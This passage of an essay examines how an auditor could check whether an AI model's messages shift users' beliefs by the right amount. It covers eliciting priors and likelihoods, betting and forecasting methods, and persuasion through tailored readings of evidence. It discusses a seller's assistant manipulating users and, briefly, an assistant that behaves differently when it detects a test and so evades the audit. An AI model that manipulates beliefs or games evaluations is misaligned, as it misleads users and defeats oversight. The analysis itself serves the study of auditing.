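Her prior odds are 0.25 (a probability of 20%) and the ratio of values is 1/3, so she reports odds of 0.083 (about 8%). The binarized rule doesn't correct this, because the prize is also worth more to her if the supplement fails.

The auditor sees only the product of the two terms on the right. A report of 8% could come from our shareholder, or from someone who believes 8% and has no shares. If the ratio of values has no limit, it could come from anyone who isn't certain. Things other than wealth can cause the same difficulty. For example, a patient betting on whether she has a serious illness may value money quite differently if she has it.

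Kadane and Winkler's *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* shows that the probabilities a person reports can depend on any other stake they have in the event, whether the method uses lotteries, promissory notes or scoring rules. Karni and Safra's *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996) addresses the same subject.

Karni was later more optimistic. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) presents an experimental design that recovers the probabilities of people who maximize expected utility, even if they value money differently in different states. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) presents two kinds of procedure for a person whose other stakes the experimenter can't see. One relies on a limit to how much satisfaction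 a person can get from money. The other first infers her stakes from her choices. If the auditor worked out that money was worth a third as much to our shareholder when the supplement worked, he could recover her true odds by multiplying her reported odds by 3.

An auditor may not need these procedures, because a check on the guarantee compares two reports from the same person. If the ratio of values stays the same, it scales the odds she reports before and after the message by the same factor. With a likelihood ratio of 6, for example, her belief rises from 20% to 60% and her report from about 8% to 33%. Both sets of odds rise sixfold, so applying Bayes' rule to her first report predicts her second exactly.

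The distortion no longer cancels if her stakes change between the reports. Suppose a worthless message leaves her belief at 20% but prompts her to sell her shares. She now has no reason to shade her report, so she reports 20%. Her reported odds have tripled, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the message changed her belief. This could matter for assistants that give financial advice. Most users have no stake in a sleep supplement large enough to matter for an $8 bet on it.

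### Small errors in small priors

Bayes' rule can magnify an ordinary rounding error in the prior. If a user reports a 1% chance that her doctor is lying to her, she may mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. After a message with a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of lying, the correct posterior is between 9% and 23%.

| Reported prior | What she may mean | Posterior at a likelihood ratio of 6 | Posterior at a likelihood ratio of 20 |
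| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 3% to 8% | 9% to 23% |
| 5% | 2.5% to 7.5% | 13% to 33% | 34% to 62% |
| 20% | 17.5% to 22.5% | 56% to 64% | 81% to 85% |
| 50% | 45% to 55% | 83% to 88% | 94% to 96% |

For a prior p and a likelihood ratio L, a small error in the prior is multiplied by about L/(1 − p + pL)² in the posterior. With a likelihood ratio of 20, this factor is about 14 for a prior of 1% and 0.18 for a prior of 50%. When the evidence is strong, the exact value of a moderate prior therefore hardly matters, but a small error in the prior for an unlikely claim can change the posterior a lot.

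Setting the tolerance in terms of odds doesn't solve this problem. The odds at 1.5% are about three times the odds at 0.5%, and Bayes' rule preserves that ratio whatever the message. To check, to within a factor of 1.25, whether someone's odds moved by the right amount, the auditor would have to know that a prior of 1% was between about 0.8% and 1.25%. Few people can report their beliefs that precisely, which makes it hard to audit messages about conspiracy theories and medical scares, since most people start out thinking such claims very unlikely.

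### Answers that change within seconds

A person may also have no exact number to report. Wolff and Folli's *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* gives the example of someone whose colleague offers him a bet on a football match. In the heat of the conversation, he thinks his team has a 60% chance of winning. On the way home, having learned nothing new, he remembers that a top scorer is injured and puts the chance at 33%. Enke and Graeber use the term *cognitive uncertainty* for people's doubt about whether they have arrived at the right answer.

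Wolff and Folli suggest that a person holds a spread of possible probabilities and draws one each time she consults her belief. To test this, they asked 58 people how likely an earlier participant was to have chosen each of four boxes, then asked again seven seconds later with no new information. 43 of the 58 named a different box as the least likely in at least two of six rounds. People were more likely to switch if their first answer was inconsistent with the box they chose for themselves, as we would expect if they were unsure.

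Switching between boxes doesn't show how far the probabilities moved, since two boxes could have been almost tied. Participants also read in the second question that the researchers were interested in whether estimates change over time. Wolff and Folli acknowledge that this might have encouraged some of them to change, but that encouragement wouldn't explain why unsure people changed more often.

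Even modest instability in a person's reports would make a check on one conversation unreliable. Suppose a user's true prior is 20%, an honest message with a likelihood ratio of 6 takes her to 60%, and each of her reports has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Bayes' rule multiplies the error in her reported prior by 1.5, and her reported posterior adds its own error. The gap between her reported posterior and the one calculated from her reported prior therefore has a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the check allows a gap of at most 5 points, an honest assistant would fail it more than half the time.

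Asking several times and taking the average would reduce the error if the answers were independent, but people can remember and repeat their earlier answers. An auditor could at least have one group of users report twice with no message in between, to measure how much answers change without one.

### How firmly a person holds a belief

If a claim is either true or false and the user knows how probable each message is in either case, one probability describes her whole prior. But many beliefs are about a rate, such as how often an assistant's answers are right, and a single percentage doesn't show how much evidence would change her mind about it.

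Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters can be read as counts of imaginary past observations. Someone with a Beta(2, 8) prior reasons as if she had already seen 2 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and another person with a Beta(20, 80) prior as if he had seen 20 and 80. Both think the next answer has a 20% chance of being right, and both add one to the relevant count after each new answer.

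| Prior | At the start | After one right answer | After five right answers in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 27% | 47% |
| Beta(20, 80) | 20% | 21% | 24% |

The total count, 10 or 100, is the strength of the prior. An auditor who knows only that a user started at 20% can't tell whether a final estimate of 47% is correct or 23 points too high.

The experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* faced this problem. Its 240 participants worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on pictures. Participants could answer themselves or let the AI answer. After each item, they learned the correct answer and reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

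To estimate the strength of participants' priors, the researchers asked them before each task what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. For a Beta prior, the two replies differ by 1/(strength + 1), so replies 9 percentage points apart imply a strength of about 10, and replies 1 point apart imply 99. When people hold firm beliefs, small changes in their replies change the estimate a lot. If the replies are 2 points apart instead of 1, the estimate falls from 99 to 49, and someone who rounds to the nearest 5% can't express the difference.

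Many of the replies were unusable. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, reports 720 cases, three per participant. The researchers could estimate a strength in 440 cases and assumed a strength of 10 in another 216, which left 64 with neither.

The assumption made little difference to the average. Participants moved 52% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes in the cases that passed the strictest checks, and 47% to 49% as far when the researchers filled in missing strengths with 5, 10 or 20. But the assumption could change the verdict for one person. Someone who starts at 50% and sees five right answers in a row should reach 75% if her prior has a strength of 5, but only 60% if it has a strength of 20.

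The average also conceals how people used the scale. Biswas and colleagues found that 67.3% of reports didn't change at all after the participant saw whether the AI was right. Among the reports that did change, the movement was 95% of what Bayes' rule prescribes. But selecting the reports that changed leaves out the smallest responses, so the 95% figure doesn't show that people were nearly Bayesian whenever they paid attention. An unchanged report could mean that the person learned nothing, learned too little to bother moving the slider, or was tired of answering.

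Rounding alone can produce this pattern. Suppose the person with the Beta(20, 80) prior rounds her reports to the nearest 5%. Four right answers in a row raise her belief to 20.8%, 21.6%, 22.3% and then 23.1%, but she reports 20% three times and then 25%. To the auditor, she appears to ignore the first three answers and overreact to the fourth, although she follows Bayes' rule throughout.

The reports carried some information, because participants who gave the AI a higher chance of being right were more likely to let it answer the next question, even after the analysis controlled for their confidence in themselves. Reports like these can show that one group trusts an assistant more than another does, but checking one person's belief to within 5 points requires far more precision.

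### Asking inside a conversation

Asking for a prior can change it. A user who has never wondered whether her doctor is lying may start to wonder when an assistant asks how likely she thinks it is. If she says 20%, she may be reluctant to move far from that number. Or the question may make her think harder about the claim and so be less susceptible to a bad argument.

The auditor can measure the average effect of asking for priors by asking a random half of users for their priors and everyone for their posteriors. If the posteriors differ between the two halves, asking for priors affected them. If posteriors have a standard deviation of 25 points, the auditor would need about 400 users in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. A difference wouldn't invalidate the check on the users who gave priors, because the belief they held after the question was their prior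 for the message. But it would mean that a guarantee checked on them might not hold for everyone else.

The number of questions is another obstacle. In *Belief Updating and Delegation*, paid participants gave 138 ratings over 30 AI answers, including 39 estimates of the probability that the AI would be right. Someone who wants help choosing a supplement would probably stop using an assistant that asked this many questions.

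An ordinary conversation can also touch on many claims. If ten messages each bear on five claims, tracking every belief takes 5 reports at the start and 50 more during the conversation. At ten seconds each, that is about nine minutes of questions, not counting questions about how strong the priors are. The answers would also give the company a detailed record of what each user believes and how easily she changes her mind, which would be useful for manipulating her.

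A more realistic plan is to ask one question in a small random sample of conversations, without telling the assistant which ones. The auditor could also choose the claim and the moment at random, and ask no user more than twice. This would provide data for tests of averages, but most messages would go unchecked. For those, the auditor would have to infer priors from what users do or settle for a range of possible priors. Even a careful answer is better recorded as a range, so "1%" might be recorded as 0.5% to 1.5%.

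## Can a person's model of the evidence be measured?

An auditor can measure a person's likelihoods for a short list of standard messages if the person answers questions about the messages before reading any of them. A likelihood ratio calculated afterwards from the person's posterior would fit any change of belief. All the known methods work poorly for free conversation.

### Asking for the two probabilities

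The direct method is to ask the person how likely the assistant is to mention a favourable trial if the supplement works, and how likely if it doesn't. If she answers 60% and 10%, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior from these numbers and her prior. This assumes that she reports her beliefs accurately and still interprets the evidence the same way when the message arrives.

A third question, how likely she is to hear about a trial, is a partial check on her accuracy. With a prior of 20%, her earlier answers imply a 20% chance. If she says 50%, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

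The smaller probability needs to be measured more precisely. If her 10% could mean anything from 5% to 15%, her likelihood ratio is between 4 and 12, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior between 50% and 75%. An error of five points either way in the 60% only moves the posterior to between 58% and 62%.

The auditor can pay for accuracy, but this is slow because someone has to find out whether the supplement works. The auditor can reward the first answer only if it does, and the second only if it doesn't. As with questions about priors, asking may also change what the auditor is trying to measure.

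With free text, the number of questions becomes very large. For two hypotheses, the auditor needs two probabilities for each kind of message, minus two overall because the probabilities under each hypothesis add up to 100%.

| What the assistant might send | Kinds of message | Probabilities to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A favourable trial or nothing | 2 | 2 |
| One of ten standard messages | 10 | 18 |
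| Three standard messages in a row | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| Text with any combination of ten features | 1,024 | 2,046 |

The auditor could cut the number of questions in the last row to 20 by assuming that she treats the features as independent given the truth, but the auditor's verdict can depend on that assumption. Suppose she thinks a mention of a trial and a quotation from a doctor each have a likelihood ratio of 3. Seeing both should take her from 20% to 69% if she thinks they occur independently given the truth, but only to 43% if she thinks they always come as a pair.

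We could show a person the finished message and ask her for its likelihood ratio, which would take only one question. But by then the message has already affected her, and she may choose a ratio that justifies the belief she now holds.

### Asking people to forecast their own beliefs

A person who can't say how probable a message is may still be able to say how likely she is to change her mind. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, combine her updating rule, which gives her posterior after each possible message, with her belief forecast, which gives the probability she assigns, before any message arrives, to ending up at each of those posteriors. An auditor can ask her about both.

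They prove that some likelihood fits both if and only if two conditions hold:

- the forecast averages to her prior;
- the posteriors she thinks possible are the ones her updating rule can produce.

If both hold, only one likelihood fits, apart from trivial differences between messages that lead to the same posterior. With a finite number of posteriors, the formula is:

probability of the message in a state = posterior for that state × forecast probability of that posterior / prior for that state

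Suppose a user thinks a supplement has a 20% chance of working. She would raise that to 60% if the assistant mentioned a trial and lower it to 10% if it didn't. She forecasts a 20% chance of ending at 60%. Her forecast averages 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, which matches her starting belief, so a likelihood exists. The probability that the assistant mentions the trial is 0.6 × 0.2/0.2 = 60% if the supplement works and 0.4 × 0.2/0.8 = 10% if it doesn't.

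With only two possible posteriors, only one forecast is consistent with her prior. If she had forecast a 40% chance of ending at 60%, her average posterior would have been 30%, and no likelihood would have fitted. Her forecast therefore tests whether she is consistent but adds no other information.

With three posteriors, the forecast does add information. The two users below have the same prior of 20% and would react the same way to each message, but one expects a useful message while the other expects small talk.

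| Message | Posterior | First user's forecast | Her likelihood (works / doesn't) | Second user's forecast | Her likelihood (works / doesn't) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable trial | 60% | 15% | 45% / 7.5% | 3% | 9% / 1.5% |
| General advice | 20% | 45% | 45% / 45% | 89% | 89% / 89% |
| Warning | 5% | 40% | 10% / 47.5% | 8% | 2% / 9.5% |

The two users have different likelihoods, but both have a likelihood ratio of 6 for the favourable trial. The forecast shows how often each user expected the message, while the ratio still comes from her prior and posterior. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio, so an auditor can't use the theorem to judge whether a move from 20% to 60% was too large. The auditor can use it only to show that the whole pattern of reactions and expectations is consistent.

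That is still useful because it closes the loophole in Molavi's theorem, which does not constrain users' expectations. A user who starts at 20% can consistently expect at most a one in three chance of ending at 60% or above. If she said beforehand that the chance was 70%, her beliefs were inconsistent before the assistant wrote anything.

Bohren and Hauser also distinguish errors in anticipating beliefs from errors in interpreting messages. Users of the seller's assistant make both kinds of error, while users of the assistant that picks people at random only misinterpret messages. An auditor who compared the second group's forecasts with outcomes would therefore find nothing wrong.

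People may also be unable to forecast their beliefs well. Bohren and Hauser cite an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann in which participants drew unbiased conclusions from their past behaviour but underestimated how much they would learn. *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) reports that participants underreacted to signals when judging the underlying state but overreacted to the same signals when forecasting outcomes. Those participants were not forecasting their own beliefs, but the result suggests that people's answers to one type of question may not reliably predict how they handle another.

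Some people may have no fixed likelihood. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) gave participants several models that could explain the same data. The most common response was to put full weight on the model that fitted best. Biases in weighting often made participants more certain about a state whatever data they saw. If such a person correctly predicted her reactions, the beliefs she forecast would average more than her prior, which would violate Bohren and Hauser's first condition.

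### Bets on the message and the truth together

Bets can supply the ratio that forecasts leave open. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, review a standard result in decision theory that recovers a person's likelihood from her choices before and after a message. The bets depend on both the truth and the message. Suppose the auditor offers the supplement user four tickets, each of which pays $100 in one case, and asks what each is worth to her:

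| | Assistant mentions a trial | Assistant doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplement works | $12 | $8 |
| Supplement doesn't work | $8 | $72 |

If she values money equally in every case, each price divided by 100 is a probability. The top row adds up to 20%, which is her prior. Her probability of the message is 12/20 = 60% if the supplement works and 8/80 = 10% if it doesn't. None of these numbers comes from her posterior.

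The auditor then compares the person's plans with her later choices. Before the conversation, she says whether, if the assistant mentions a trial, she would prefer a fixed sum or a ticket that pays $100 if the supplement works. With the prices above, she should prefer the ticket to $50 but prefer $70 to the ticket. After the assistant mentions a trial, she chooses again.

The theorem covers people who maximize expected utility. Such a person's later choices match her plans in every such comparison if and only if her posteriors follow from Bayes' rule with the likelihood in her bets, and this likelihood is unique. If she now turns down $70 for the ticket, she has moved further than her own likelihood allows. She can't justify the change by claiming an unusual view of the evidence, because her bets already revealed her view.

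The auditor therefore doesn't need the full likelihood and can ask only for the person's plan: "If the assistant tells you about a favourable trial, how likely will you think it is that the supplement works?" This takes one question per message instead of two, and the answer is the number that the auditor will compare with the person's posterior.

The plan is only as reliable as the description of the message it was based on. A user who planned for "a favourable trial" may have imagined one with twenty volunteers and then read about one with ten thousand. It would be sensible for her to change her belief more than she had planned, but this would look like a failure. A more detailed description would avoid the problem, but a description that included every detail would be the message itself.

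Like other payments for beliefs, these bets need someone to settle them. Noor and Yang point out that bets about the source can be especially hard to settle. For example, a user may suspect that a message came from a scammer. The experimenter may not have thought of that possibility, and may have no way to find out whether it was true.

### Telling people the likelihood

An auditor might avoid these questions by telling users how the assistant behaves. If a user believed this description, her likelihood would be the stated one. Noor and Yang's main result concerns people who only partly believe the likelihood they are told.

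In their example, someone receives a text from a sibling's number asking for money. She takes the request at face value if the sibling often texts but suspects a scam if the sibling usually phones, even though a genuine text would be equally good evidence of need in both cases. If someone fully trusts the stated likelihood, only the likelihood ratio should matter, but if she has doubts, a message that was improbable under every hypothesis is also a reason to question the source.

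Noor and Yang show that a person who otherwise satisfies their conditions for Bayesian updating will behave as if her likelihood were a weighted average:

trust × stated likelihood + (1 − trust) × alternative likelihood

Suppose a user starts out 20% confident that a supplement works. She gives the stated figures a weight of 75% and gives the remaining 25% to the suspicion that the assistant would mention a trial 90% of the time whether or not the supplement works. An analyst can recover both the 75% weight and the suspected 90% rate by varying the stated figures and observing her posteriors.

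| Stated figures (works / doesn't) | Stated ratio | Her ratio | Her posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% / 10% | 6 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 30% / 5% | 6 | 1.71 | 30% |
| 80% / 20% | 4 | 2.2 | 35% |

The auditor sees only the stated figures and the person's prior and posteriors. The first two rows have the same stated ratio but different posteriors, which reveals her distrust. Dividing her weighted averages by her trust leaves their ratio unchanged, so the auditor can treat her suspicion as an amount to add to each stated probability. The first two rows give two equations, whose solution is to add 0.3 in both states. The auditor can then test this result on the third row by predicting her posterior before she reports it. The predicted ratio is (0.8 + 0.3)/(0.2 + 0.3) = 2.2, which gives a posterior of 35%.

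The method assumes that her trust and her alternative stay the same while the stated figures change. But a user who hears three different sets of figures about one assistant will probably stop believing any of them. The auditor could spread the figures over several similar assistants, but would then have to assume that she trusts them equally.

Partial trust seems to be common. Noor and Yang describe an experiment by Saeed in which people with the same prior and likelihood ratio changed their beliefs less, on average, when the message was rarer under both hypotheses. In another experiment, by Hu, 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in the stated process. Disclosure therefore can't replace measuring a person's model of the evidence. In the experiment with faces, disclosure barely changed what participants believed about the AI's accuracy.

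### Working backwards from behaviour

Researchers who study perception have long tried to infer people's priors and likelihoods from behaviour. They have to separate both from the loss function, which describes how bad each kind of mistake is, because behaviour depends on all three.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (2014), explain why a change in the prior, likelihood or loss can be offset by changes in the other two. A Bayesian chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. To compare responses, she multiplies the prior, likelihood and loss for each possible state and adds up the products. Her choice therefore stays the same if we multiply each of the three by its own function of the state, as long as those functions multiply to a constant.

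Buying a supplement is a simple case. A user buys it if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: her prior odds that it works, her likelihood ratio, and the ratio of her gain if it works to her loss if it doesn't.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Gain relative to loss | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 43% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

All three users buy the supplement. The first found the message persuasive, the second badly wants better sleep, and the third already half believed in the supplement. An auditor who saw only the purchases could not tell that the message influenced the first user three times as much as it did the others.

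Acerbi and colleagues list three ways to reduce the ambiguity: a theory that restricts the likelihood, a reward that fixes the loss, and measurements from other experiments or conditions. A reward alone isn't enough here. If the auditor varied the price and knew exactly what the supplement was worth to the user, the auditor could infer posterior odds of 1.5 from her purchases, but not how much of that came from her prior.

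Rewards may also fail to determine a person's loss function. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) note in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* that people's costs can include mental and physical effort as well as the goals of the task. This is one reason an unmoved slider is hard to interpret.

### Changing the amount of noise

*Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) proves when the components can be separated. In its model, a person sees a stimulus, such as a tilted line, and her senses register the angle with random noise. She combines this reading with a prior over angles, then reports the angle that minimizes her expected loss. The loss is the size of the error raised to a power n, so n = 2 gives squared error.

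The precision of her senses at each angle, J(θ), is recoverable even if the loss is unknown. If responses to two nearby angles overlap very little, her senses distinguish them well. When the loss is known, her prior is recoverable too, because it determines the direction and size of her average errors. For squared error and small noise:

average error at θ = (1/J(θ)) × (slope of the log prior at θ) + (slope of 1/J at θ)

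When n is unknown, the prior and the loss become confounded. With a single small level of noise, a person with prior f₁ and power n₁ behaves in the same way as someone with power n₂ and prior

f₂(θ) ∝ f₁(θ) × J(θ)^((n₂ − n₁)/4)

The symbol ∝ means that f₂ is rescaled to add up to 1. If she reports the single most probable angle, which corresponds to n approaching 0, −1 replaces 0 in the formula. Suppose J is four times as high for vertical lines as for diagonal ones. A person with a flat prior and n = 2 will give the same responses as someone with n = 4 who thinks vertical lines are twice as common as diagonal ones. The extra factor disappears, leaving the prior identified, only if J is the same at every angle.

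The remedy is to vary the noise, for example by showing the line for different lengths of time. Two combinations of prior and loss that predict the same errors at one noise level usually predict different errors at another. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much noise each setting produces, only that the amounts differ.

In simulations, 40,000 trials at one noise level were not always enough to identify the loss function, while 10,000 trials spread over four levels were enough to recover the prior, precision and loss in the examples that Hahn and colleagues show. They found the same effect in data from people who had reproduced the angle of patterns shown for 20 to 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials at one display duration, the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5 points of log-likelihood, a measure of fit. With 2,000 trials from two very different durations,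 the gap could exceed 20. The full set of about 10,000 trials supported a nearly flat prior and a loss function with a high power, such as n = 8, rather than the squared error that earlier researchers often assumed.

The proofs cover small amounts of noise and stimuli that vary along one dimension, though the simulations extend to more noise. Some models can't be identified however many noise levels an experimenter tests. Hahn and colleagues show that such models are vanishingly rare mathematically, but one of them is a standard model of how people judge durations and other magnitudes. To identify that model, the experimenter has to change which stimuli people see, so that their prior or senses adapt.

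A more serious limit for an auditor is that the model uses the same description of the noise to generate the person's readings and to represent how she interprets them, so she is never wrong about her own senses. A user of the seller's assistant is wrong about the assistant, and the auditor needs to find that error. Acerbi and colleagues' model does allow a person's internal likelihood to differ from the real noise, but it has more quantities to estimate.

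### What could play the part of noise in a conversation?

An auditor could add noise to a conversation by sometimes replacing the assistant's message with a random one. Suppose a computer replaces it with a known probability g, and the replacement mentions a favourable trial half the time regardless of the truth. Users know the rule but can't tell which messages are replacements. If a user thinks that the assistant itself would mention a trial 60% of the time when the supplement works and 10% when it doesn't, she should respond as follows:

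| Chance of a replacement (g) | Message if works / doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% / 10% | 6 | 60% |
| 20% | 58% / 18% | 3.2 | 45% |
| 50% | 55% / 30% | 1.8 | 31% |
| 100% | 50% / 50% | 1 | 20% |

The last row reveals her prior, because the message then carries no information. The first row gives her likelihood ratio. The third row distinguishes likelihoods of 60% and 10% from other pairs with a ratio of 6. If her likelihoods were 30% and 5%, for instance, her posterior at g = 50% would be 27%. These three rows determine all three unknowns, so her posterior at g = 20% tests whether she follows Bayes' rule.

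The design requires only one message and reports of her posterior, but she must also believe the stated value of g, which is doubtful if her trust is partial. She can't read the same message four times as if it were new, so the auditor must use either four claims for which she has the same prior and likelihood, or four groups of similar users. If the auditor uses groups, the result describes the group rather than any one member.

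Other ways of making evidence weaker seem less suitable. The auditor could vary the number of people in a trial, but users have their own views about how much that matters. Cutting the reading time would add noise to what users take in but would not change their beliefs about why the assistant chose the message.

### Measuring the assistant instead

The accurate standard requires the true message process, which an auditor can estimate by running the assistant many times. Suppose the assistant mentions a favourable trial for 600 of 1,000 supplements that work and 100 of 1,000 that don't. The estimated likelihood ratio is 6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 7.3. For a user with a prior of 20%, Bayes' rule then gives a posterior between 55% and 65%, so sampling error alone can be as large as a tolerance of 5 points. Rare messages require far more data. If the assistant sent a message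 for 0.6% of working supplements and 0.1% of useless ones, the auditor would need about 120,000 supplements of each kind to reach the same precision, which is more than exist.

Free text causes trouble here as well. An exact paragraph will almost never appear twice, so the auditor has to sort messages into classes, and the choice of classes can change the verdict. Suppose the favourable trials divide as follows:

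| Message | If works | If it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any favourable trial | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Large independent trial | 40% | 2% | 20 | 83% |
| Small trial paid for by the seller | 20% | 8% | 2.5 | 38% |

A user who reads about the small trial and moves her belief to 60% passes if the auditor uses the broad class, but fails by about 22 points if the auditor distinguishes between the trials. Finer classes are closer to what she read, but leave fewer examples for estimating each probability. The auditor should fix the classes before seeing any users' beliefs, so that they can't be chosen to produce a preferred result.

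The test conversations also have to resemble real ones. An assistant may mention a trial more readily to someone who already sounds enthusiastic, so the relevant probabilities depend on everything the user has written so far. The assistant may also be better informed about the test claims, which have known answers, than about open questions. If it behaves differently when it detects a test, the counts would not reflect its behavior in real conversations.

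Even a perfect measurement of the assistant would not reveal the user's own likelihood. Noor and Yang analyse cases where people only partly trust a true description of a process. Suppose an assistant gives the right verdict on a supplement 90% of the time, whether or not the supplement works. Its users think there is a 50% chance that this figure is right and a 50% chance that the verdicts are coin tosses, so they treat the verdicts as 70% accurate.

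A user who starts at 80% will rise to 90% after a favourable verdict and fall to 63% after an unfavourable one. If 80% of such supplements work, favourable verdicts arrive 74% of the time, so her average posterior is 83%. If a user starts at 20% and 20% of the supplements work, the same calculation gives an average posterior of 17%. On average, both kinds of user become more confident in what they already thought, even though the assistant is honest and everyone applies Bayes' rule to what they believe about it. After an unfavourable verdict, the first user is 32 points above the accurate standard, and the auditor can't tell from the assistant's measured accuracy that distrust was the cause.

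## What if the message changes how the person reads the evidence?

A likelihood measured before a conversation is a poor benchmark if the conversation replaces it. An estate agent who says that houses on a street are expensive because of the schools may only be offering a buyer a way to connect two facts he already knew. An assistant can likewise offer a user a new way to interpret her sleep diary or blood test. She may then apply Bayes' rule perfectly, but with a likelihood she didn't have before the conversation.

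### Adopting the reading that fits best

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, worked out how far a persuader can move someone without giving her any new information. Their listener has a prior, some data, and a reading of the data, which is a likelihood. The persuader can't change the prior or the data, but can offer a different reading. The listener compares how probable each reading makes the data, and adopts the new one if it does at least as well as her own. This probability is the reading's *fit*:

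fit = prior × probability of the data if the claim is true + (1 − prior) × probability of the data if it is false

She then applies Bayes' rule with the reading she has adopted.

Suppose a user with a 20% prior that the supplement works takes it for a week and sleeps well. She thinks a good week has a 60% chance if the supplement works and 35% if it doesn't. The fit of her reading is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 40%, and her belief rises to 0.12/0.40 = 30%. The seller's assistant aims to raise it further.

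| Reading | Good week if it works | Good week if it doesn't | Fit | Belief it leads to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her own | 60% | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| An ambitious one | 100% | 5% | 24% | 83% |
| The most persuasive one she would adopt | 100% | 25% | 40% | 50% |

She rejects the ambitious reading because it makes her good week less probable than her own reading does. Nothing the assistant offers can take her above 50%, for the following reason:

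1. By Bayes' rule, her posterior is her prior times the probability of the data if the claim is true, divided by the fit.
2. That probability can't exceed 1, so her posterior is at most prior/fit.
3. She adopts a new reading only if its fit is at least 40%, so her posterior is at most 0.2/0.4 = 50%.

This is the earlier cap on a message's probability, applied to data the person already has. The persuader faces a trade-off, because a reading that changes the person's belief a lot has to make the data improbable, which makes the reading unconvincing. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example is a basketball player who makes one free throw. Nobody could persuade a fan that this shows he is the next LeBron James, because players often make free throws and players like James are extremely rare.

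### When the data are noisy

The bound is the listener's prior divided by the fit, which is the probability of the data under her own reading. If the fit is no higher than the prior, the bound is at least 100% and has no effect. This is nearly always the case when the data are detailed and noisy.

Suppose the user keeps a diary for ten nights and sleeps well on six of them. She thinks each night has a 60% chance of being good if the supplement works and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The exact sequence of good and bad nights then has a probability of about 0.1%. The assistant tells her that the bad nights all followed late meals, so a working supplement would produce exactly this pattern and a useless one never would. This reading has a fit of 20%, about 200 times that of her own, and if she accepts it as possible, she becomes certain that the supplement works. If she had recorded only "six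 good nights out of ten", her own reading would have had a fit of 21%, and the assistant could have raised her belief that the supplement works to at most 93%. A persuader can therefore gain a lot of influence just by drawing attention to details.

More data of this kind make the problem worse, because a longer diary is even less probable under her own reading. Data help her only if they leave little room for interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that enough unambiguous data will rule out any given false belief. They also prove that a persuader can use enough ambiguous data to induce any belief the unambiguous data haven't ruled out.

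Knowing the correct reading doesn't protect people either. In another of their examples, an investor looks at an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor correctly believes that one unknown chance of success applies to all five, and considers every value equally likely beforehand. This reading has a fit of 1.7% and gives the next startup a 57% chance. The entrepreneur says that the first two startups no longer count because things are different now. That reading is false, but it fits better, at 8.3%, so the investor adopts it and raises the forecast to 80%. An investor who was open to any reading could end up with a forecast of 99%.

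Competition between persuaders tends to stop people from learning anything, so a second assistant arguing the other side may not correct the first. This is because the reading that fits best is one on which the data were bound to turn out as they did whether or not the claim is true. The data then have a probability of 100% in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener stays at her prior. If an assistant explains away a genuine warning this way, the user's belief moves too little, which the guarantee also forbids.

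These results assume that listeners can't come up with their own interpretations and don't ask why someone is offering them this one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that the main results still hold if listeners require a better fit from biased persuaders. Still, a user who realised that the assistant wrote its explanation after seeing her diary would have good reason to give less weight to how well it fits.

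### A story for every result

A persuader can also offer several readings before the data arrive. In the model in *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024), the listener adopts whichever reading fits best once she sees the result. Aina's example is a politician who tells voters both that elections are fair and that they are rigged. A voter who expects him to win finds the first claim more plausible if he wins and the second more plausible if he loses. Either way, she becomes more confident that he is the legitimate winner.

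A Bayesian with a single likelihood could not do this, because her posteriors have to average to her prior. Suppose a supplement is about to be tested in a trial, and a user's prior that it works is 20%. The seller's assistant tells her two stories. In one, trials are reliable. In the other, sellers of useless products often rig their trials, while honest trials are too short to detect any benefit.

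| Story | Favourable result (works / doesn't) | Unfavourable result (works / doesn't) | Fit if favourable | Fit if unfavourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials are reliable | 100% / 25% | 0% / 75% | 40% | 60% |
| Sellers rig trials | 0% / 40% | 100% / 60% | 32% | 68% |

If the result is favourable, the first story fits it better and her probability rises to 50%. If the result is unfavourable, the second story fits it better and her probability rises to 0.2/0.68 = 29%.

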